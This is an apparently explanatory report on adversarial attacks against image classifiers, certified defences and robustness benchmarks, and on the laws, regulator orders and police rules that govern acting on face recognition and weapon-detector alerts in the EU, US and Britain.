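An AutoAttack result is an upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, since a better attack could lower it. The leaderboard's founding paper, *RobustBench*, therefore invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular models, so that developers cannot just fit their defences to the standard test. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack derived from a different formulation of the problem, gave about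 the same results as AutoAttack. The published figures for leading models are therefore probably somewhat too high, but by much less than the earlier figures were.

### What the best models achieve

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 had risen to 65.87% by late 2020. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a 2024 model as the most robust, at 75.28%. It also compares the clean accuracy of all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of ordinary networks. The last column of the table gives the average difference in clean accuracy from an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

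| Test images | Perturbation budget | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Average difference in clean accuracy, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total (ℓ2) | 95.51% | 87.28% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.52 points |

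The ℓ2 size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum perturbation size for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet figure of 62.12% is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figure.

*VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint, and some of its figure captions contradict its tables. About half of its design comparisons use a related network as a stand-in, because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact design. Without those comparisons, the average difference is −13.96 points on CIFAR-100 and changes by less than a point on the other datasets. Bunzel calls the loss universal, which is true when robust models are compared with the best ordinary models. Comparisons between matched designs show small exceptions, the largest being a robust model that scored 0.40 points higher than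 its stand-in.

The list ends in 2024. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported a CIFAR-10 model with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy by their own evaluation. The model is close to the list's leader in robustness and makes about a third fewer errors on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, their model had 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy. They did not train the same network without attacks, so the results don't show how much the robust training reduced clean accuracy.

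Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. An ordinary WideResNet, the usual network design in these tests, mislabels 4.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures in Bunzel's reference data. Suppose an attack always fools it, while the most robust model in the table mislabels 6.4% of ordinary pictures and 24.7% of attacked ones. If q is the share of pictures under attack, the two make equally many errors when

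0.040 (1 − q) + q = 0.064 (1 − q) + 0.247 q

which gives a q of about 3%. Below that, the robust model makes more errors in total. An operator might still prefer it if an error caused by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary one.

### Computing, data and a possible ceiling

Each step of PGD requires another forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training update take about nine times as much computation.

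Adversarial training also needs far more pictures than ordinary training. With too few, a network keeps improving on the attacked training pictures while its robust accuracy on new ones falls, which researchers call robust overfitting. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so developers add artificial ones from image generators. Wu and colleagues measured the benefit on one of their smaller networks. Trained on real photographs alone, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training pictures were artificial, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Part of the accuracy loss that seems to come from making a network robust is therefore due to a shortage of data.

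Bartoldson and colleagues trained on hundreds of millions of artificial pictures and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. They also trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results and extended the curves to larger scales. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, however much computing and data a developer adds. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. An extrapolation this long is uncertain, and a better training method would change it.

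The ceiling on robust accuracy may come partly from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network had mislabelled. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because too few of the four could reliably name the original object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the three people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

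Three researchers are a small and unrepresentative panel, but their results suggest that a budget of 8/255 can visibly change what a tiny picture shows, at least when the attack targets a robust network. A model that gave all of those pictures their original labels would disagree with people, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target for this test.

### A guarantee from random noise

AutoAttack tests a classifier against four attacks, but a classifier that withstands all four may still be fooled by another. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within a stated perturbation budget can change the label. Talluri attributes one of these defences, randomised smoothing, to Cohen and colleagues.

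The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ at every pixel value. If the leading label has a probability of at least pA under this noise, and every other label has at most pB, the answer stays the same for any change whose ℓ2 size is below

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

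The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5 and these two probabilities,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts its noisy copies only slightly. The old and new sets of copies still largely overlap, so the votes cannot change much. In the worst case, a change of size R lowers the leading label's share of the votes by R/σ standard deviations on a normal curve. Here that is 1.16 / 0.5, or about 2.33 standard deviations, which lowers the share from 99% to 50%, level with the second-place label.

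A radius of 1.16 protects small pictures better than large ones. Spread evenly, it allows a change of about 5 steps out of 255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, but less than one step in each of the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input.

The guarantee also makes recognition harder and requires more computation. The network has to recognise objects through noise, which at σ = 0.5 typically moves a pixel value by half the range from black to white. The program also has to estimate the probabilities from samples, because their true values are unknown. To be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies of an image that all receive the same label. For a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, that is nearly 14,000 classifications a second.

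The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, and the label may still be wrong. Other certificates come from verifiers, which are programs that analyse a network's arithmetic directly. Verifiers can contain bugs, and Talluri cites a test that found some in three established verifiers.

### Guarantees against patches

Because an adversarial patch covers only one area, a certified defence can classify many small parts of the picture separately and let them vote.

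A picture 32 pixels wide can be cut into 32 overlapping vertical bands, each 4 pixels wide, with one starting at every column and the last ones wrapping round to the left edge. Each band gives one vote for a label. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. At worst, it moves all eight votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. If the vote was 25 to 7, the leader still wins by 17 to 15, whatever the patch looks like. If the vote was 23 to 9, the leader is not guaranteed to win.

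Each band shows only an eighth of the picture, so the network will recognise fewer objects than it would from the whole. The guarantee also depends on the size of the patch in the image, which changes with its distance from the camera. At half the distance, the same sticker is 10 pixels wide and touches 13 bands, and a vote of 25 to 7 is no longer safe. A patterned shirt that fills most of the picture would touch nearly every band.

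### Some classes gain less

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The network correctly labelled 93% of unaltered cars and 67% of cars under a PGD attack with a budget of 8. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%.

A likely reason for the gap is that cats resemble dogs and other animals in CIFAR-10, and a budget of 8 covers more of the difference between two similar classes than between a car and a bird. A shortage of cat pictures does not explain it, since CIFAR-10 has as many cats as cars. The training formula allows such gaps because it minimises an average over all pictures, which a network can lower while remaining poor at one class. *VanillaBench*'s results for CIFAR-100 fit the explanation based on similarity, since that dataset has many similar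 classes and robust models lose most clean accuracy there. But CIFAR-100 also has fewer pictures per class, which could have the same effect.

A buyer would therefore need separate robust accuracy figures for the classes that matter. A traffic sign system could have good average robust accuracy and still often misclassify stop signs under attack.

### Outside the budget

Adversarial training protects a classifier against the changes allowed to the attack used in training, but the protection weakens as the changes grow. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Guessing would give 10%.

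Stickers and clothing can change an image by much more than these limits allow. The adversarial eyeglass frames covered about 9,000 colour values. Moving each value by half its range makes a change with an ℓ2 size of about 47, roughly 40 times the certified radius of 1.16. Each value also moves 16 times as far as a limit of 8 steps allows. A network that passes every test within those limits can still misidentify someone wearing the glasses.

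A developer can train against other attacks, since the inner maximum in the training formula works for any set of changes, including patches at random positions. But the developer has to choose the set beforehand, and each addition makes training require more computation. Talluri describes a benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

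Adversarial training has some benefit even when there is no attacker. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models in *PRBench* and found that adversarial training usually made networks more reliable under small random perturbations, such as noise. Training methods aimed only at random perturbations kept clean accuracy higher but protected less against attacks.

Adversarial training does not cover unfamiliar scenes, because every picture it uses differs from a training photograph by at most a few steps per pixel value. The method therefore adds no new objects, poses or places. The title of a 2026 study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, makes the related point that a network can resist small changes without sorting pictures the way people do. The clarinet that set off a school's gun detector had no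 perturbation on it, and training against perturbations would not have taught the detector what a clarinet looks like.

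## What rules and checks apply before anyone acts on a label?

Even the most robust classifiers make mistakes, so people's safety also depends on what someone must do before acting on a label. The EU has the broadest rules, but most do not apply yet. In the United States, the main limits come from lawsuits and a regulator's orders. Britain is preparing its first law specifically about police face recognition.

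### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include face identification but not the face verification that unlocks a phone. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to make high-risk systems suitably accurate and to state the accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum accuracy. A developer might comply by giving an overall percentage, which wouldn't tell the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) how many alarms will be false.

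Article 15 also requires developers to take measures "where appropriate" against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The article does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a robust accuracy that a system must reach. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards and benchmarks that are meant to add the missing detail. A developer who tests only against attacks will miss another kind of failure that Nolte and colleagues point out, in which a model's output can change unexpectedly because its inputs differ from the training data.

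Article 5 bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. When police search recorded images, Article 26 forbids them from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. A match followed by a line-up might satisfy that rule, even if the same resemblance misled both the software and the witness.

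Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Before a deployer acts on a face identification, at least two competent people must each confirm it. However, EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from the second confirmation on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I. Even then, Article 15 will not cover some of the systems that have failed elsewhere,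 because Annex III does not mention weapon detection in schools and the Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle safety law.

### Two orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has instead used its general powers against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) first case of this kind against a user of face recognition concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that ran the technology in hundreds of stores. The system falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). The FTC alleged that the company had no procedure for tracking how many matches were false or what employees did because of them, according to Compliance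 Chief 360's *FTC Bans Rite Aid from Using Facial Recognition for Five Years*. Employees could later report a "bad match", and company policy required them to, but Rite Aid allegedly did nothing to enforce the policy.

Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years. To use such systems for certain purposes after that, it must set up a monitoring programme, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The order binds only Rite Aid, but other retailers can read the allegations as a list of what the FTC expects.

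The FTC's case against Evolv, whose scanners check students in Baltimore City, was about advertising. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and reduce staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. Evolv agreed to an order, which the FTC submitted to a court in its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order bars the company from making unsupported claims about weapon detection and lets certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

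Evolv told NBC Chicago that the inquiry concerned the wording of its past marketing. The FTC's order limits what Evolv may claim and leaves schools to decide how they use the scanners. The commissioners disagreed about the order's remedy for customers, a right to cancel their contracts. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak argued that this rewrote existing contracts and went beyond the injunctions the law allowed. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson considered it a proper injunction because it stopped Evolv from holding customers to contracts it had won through misrepresentation.

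### Detroit's limits on arrests

Detroit agreed to stricter rules to settle the lawsuit by Robert Williams, the man police arrested over stolen watches. The city also paid him $300,000, Ed White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The table summarises the main rules from the agreement, which is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

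| Step | What Detroit police must do |
|---|---|
| Search | Use a still image, and search only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion |
| Choice of candidate | Have a second examiner and a supervisor sign off on the examiner's choice |
| Line-up | Have an independent and reliable reason to suspect the person, use a real eyewitness and show a photograph that did not come from the face search |
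| Arrest | Have independent, reliable evidence besides the match and the line-up |

Several of these rules would have protected Williams. Stealing watches from a shop is not on the list of crimes, the contractor who picked him from the line-up had not seen the theft, and police arranged the line-up because of the match.

Examiners must also disclose how many other photographs of the candidate the database holds and when each was taken. Suppose the database contains four photographs of a man and only the oldest resembles the suspect. A defence lawyer could argue that the other three are evidence against the match, but only if the lawyer knows they exist.

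The police department had to audit its cases back to February 2017 for arrests and warrants that lacked independent evidence, and notify prosecutors about any it found. An officer who breaks the face recognition rules can be dismissed. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Until then, the department may not propose weaker rules, but afterward it could ask the city's police board to relax them.

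### Britain in late 2026

Britain has no comprehensive statute on police face recognition, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the existing rules "a vast patchwork system". In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live face recognition. The system had matched one claimant, Shaun Thompson, to a watchlist picture of his brother. The court found that the force's revised policy constrained its use of the technology enough to make that use lawful, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

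On 4 November 2026, the government announced plans for a law that would allow live face recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present. It also wants independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the framework would also cover other public bodies. The announcement sets no threshold and no maximum rate of false alerts.

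William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans, but two weeks later the Police Reform Bill had still not reached Parliament. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, whether the watchdog would have enough resources, and how anyone would enforce the rules in shops. The government has promised a separate code for businesses, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wants to be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*.

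### Independent evidence before an arrest

Requiring police to have independent evidence would probably have prevented more wrongful arrests than any other check on them. Jalil Richardson's time cards placed him at work in another state, and Robert Dillon lived about 300 miles from the restaurant. The requirement would also have helped the man whose Facebook photographs a sex offender had copied, since police would have needed more than his face to connect him to the messages.

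The protection offered by a rule requiring independent evidence depends on what counts as independent. Detroit police already had a rule that a match could not be the only basis for an arrest, yet Metro Times, a local newspaper, reports that they wrongly arrested two more people under it. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, every such arrest in the city relied on a line-up based solely on a face match. The older rule therefore let police use a line-up that came from the match as evidence supporting it, a gap that the settlement closed.

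A second look at the photographs does not count as independent evidence either. In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. They held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest.

Detroit's three sign-offs have the same weakness. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, people wrongly accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes. If three reviewers made independent errors at that rate, all three would accept the wrong person in about 0.9% of cases (0.21³). If the same pairs fooled all three, the rate would stay at 21%. The true figure for trained examiners probably lies between those two rates, so the sign-offs are a useful filter but cannot replace an alibi check.

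British investigators are supposed to corroborate a facial recognition match before they act on it, but inspectors found that they did not always do so, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two thirds of the users surveyed could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

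Supervision was also weak. Police forces must audit 1% of their search records, but only two audited the correct number and ten audited more, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Seven forces had no auditor, two auditors could not get into the database, and 22 forces sent incomplete returns or none. Detroit's threat of dismissal and court action gives officers a stronger reason to comply, though its effect on wrongful arrests is unproven.

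The usual objection is that obtaining phone records or an employer's time cards takes longer than showing a witness six photographs, and a dangerous suspect may hurt somebody in the meantime. The objection has some force in a kidnapping but little in Richardson's case, where a phone call to his employer could have raised doubts about the match.

### Thresholds tested on local cameras

Laboratory tests give a deployer a starting point for the threshold, but scores vary with the camera, the lighting and the people passing by, so local tests are valuable too. Essex Police paused its deployments and revised its procedures because of the results from its own cameras.

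A local test can measure the total number of false alerts fairly quickly. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits a day and will accept one false alert a week, or one in 70,000 visits. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, it needs about 210,000 visits without a false alert, which takes three weeks. Staff would have to check alerts without confronting anyone during the test, and repeated visits by the same customers would make the result less certain.

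Checking a single group takes much longer. If 5% of visitors belong to that group, the shop would need 420 days to collect as many visits from them. Local tests therefore cannot replace large laboratory comparisons between groups. A shop like those in the Rite Aid case could use both, first rejecting algorithms whose performance differs widely between groups and then testing overall performance on its own cameras.

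A stricter threshold also causes problems for the deployer. British police reversed an increase after forces complained about losing leads. By contrast, when Evolv introduced settings in 2023 to make its scanners better at detecting knives, false alarms increased and schools needed more staff, according to the FTC's allegations in BABL AI's *FTC Settles with Evolv Technologies Over False AI Security Claims*. Schools that choose a threshold based on how many staff they can afford may miss more knives.

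### Published counts of false alarms

Rite Aid would have found it harder to overlook its false matches if it had been required to count them. Publishing the counts also lets outsiders spot patterns. For example, the Metropolitan Police's figures showed how many of the people its live cameras falsely flagged were from ethnic minorities.

Many published figures cannot be used this way. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests during those operations, but neither number measures how many people officers stopped by mistake. Suffolk's police reported four arrests across three operations, but two of the arrests came during a deployment that produced no face recognition alerts. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition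 guardrails and oversight*.

A useful record would give, for each group, the number of people scanned, the alerts, the false alerts, and how many false alerts led to a stop, a search or an arrest. Most systems already log alerts, so the main extra work would be recording what happened afterwards. If the counts are published, a force that counts carefully could look worse than one that doesn't, so every force has to use the same definitions. There is little direct evidence that publishing counts reduces errors. The counts also can't include missed weapons or missed matches, so deployers have to look for those with planted tests.

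### Attack testing of the whole system

Testing the network alone can make a product look more or less vulnerable than it is. Most of the sign-hiding attacks that had worked on research detectors failed on production cars, but posters disguised as street art fooled two cars on almost every drive. A tester therefore has to attack the product as people use it, including its camera, cropping, threshold, memory and human reviewers.

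Such a test might have revealed the weakness that let a student carry a hunting knife through a school scanner in Utica. It would also catch crude attacks, such as the strip of tape on a speed limit sign, if testers tried household materials as well as optimised patterns. It would not have helped Williams, Richardson or Dillon, because no attacker had tried to frame them.

The best argument for this check is that it finds faults that developers can then repair. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence of safety, because a different attacker may try something else. For example, McAfee failed to repeat its tape attack on newer hardware, but its testing was limited. A software update can also make old results worthless, so deployers would need to pay for repeated tests. Small schools could hardly afford this, but the supplier could pay for one independent test of each version and share the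 results with all its customers. Public reports can help attackers, so testers might publish the success rates at once and withhold the attack patterns until the supplier has dealt with them.

### Cancellations that reach everyone

At Kenwood High School the reviewers did their job, and a cancellation that reached everyone who had seen the alert could have kept the police away. This is harder than it sounds when many people receive alerts. Fifteen people from the schools and the police received that one. If each had a 5% chance of missing the cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would miss it was

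1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

With three recipients, it would be about 14%. Sending unreviewed alerts to fewer people may therefore help more than improving the wording of the cancellation. The supplier could also make the cancellation replace the original picture, so that anyone who opens the old alert sees that reviewers have dismissed it. Anyone who has already passed the alert on must also be able to cancel that report. At Kenwood, neither the school's police officer nor the precinct he called had any reason to expect a correction.

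The inspector general's recommendations followed much of this logic, but nobody has shown by measurement that the changes work. A school district could test them in a drill by sending a marked test alert, canceling it a minute later, and asking every recipient and the police dispatcher what they believed was happening. The drill would cost little, and repeating it at night or after school would show whether the changes work in the conditions in which Kenwood's procedure failed.

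Reviewing alerts before sending them would delay the response to a real gun, and reviewers can also cancel a true alarm by mistake. A district could reduce the risk from delay by letting a principal lock the doors on an unreviewed alert, but calling armed officers only after a reviewer has confirmed the weapon. Locking the doors because the system mistook a clarinet for a gun would frighten students, but it would not lead officers to point guns at them.
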